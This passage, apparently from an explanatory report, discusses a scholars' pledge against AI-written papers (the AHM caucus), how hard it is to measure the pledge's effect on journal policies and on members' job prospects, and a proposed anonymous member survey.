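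No journal or department policy can be traced to the pledge. Actu Alt Plus points out that people join by signing publicly and that the pledge is not a rule of any journal or university. If a journal does restrict AI-written papers next year, it will be hard to know whether its editors were responding to the AHM, the Leiden Declaration or the number of submissions.

It is also unknown how much membership might hurt young members' job prospects. A hiring committee can look up caucus members on the AHM's public list. A sympathetic department might use the list to find suitable candidates, while another might worry that a caucus member would produce fewer papers or refuse to join an AI project. Unsuccessful applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. The AHM was also less than three months old at the beginning of December, and many American departments make their offers early in the new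 year.

The AHM could collect better evidence by asking its members, anonymously, whether they have ended a contract, turned down an offer or lost an opportunity because of the pledge. By asking again after the spring hiring season, it could also learn whether caucus members found jobs as often as comparable members who use AI.
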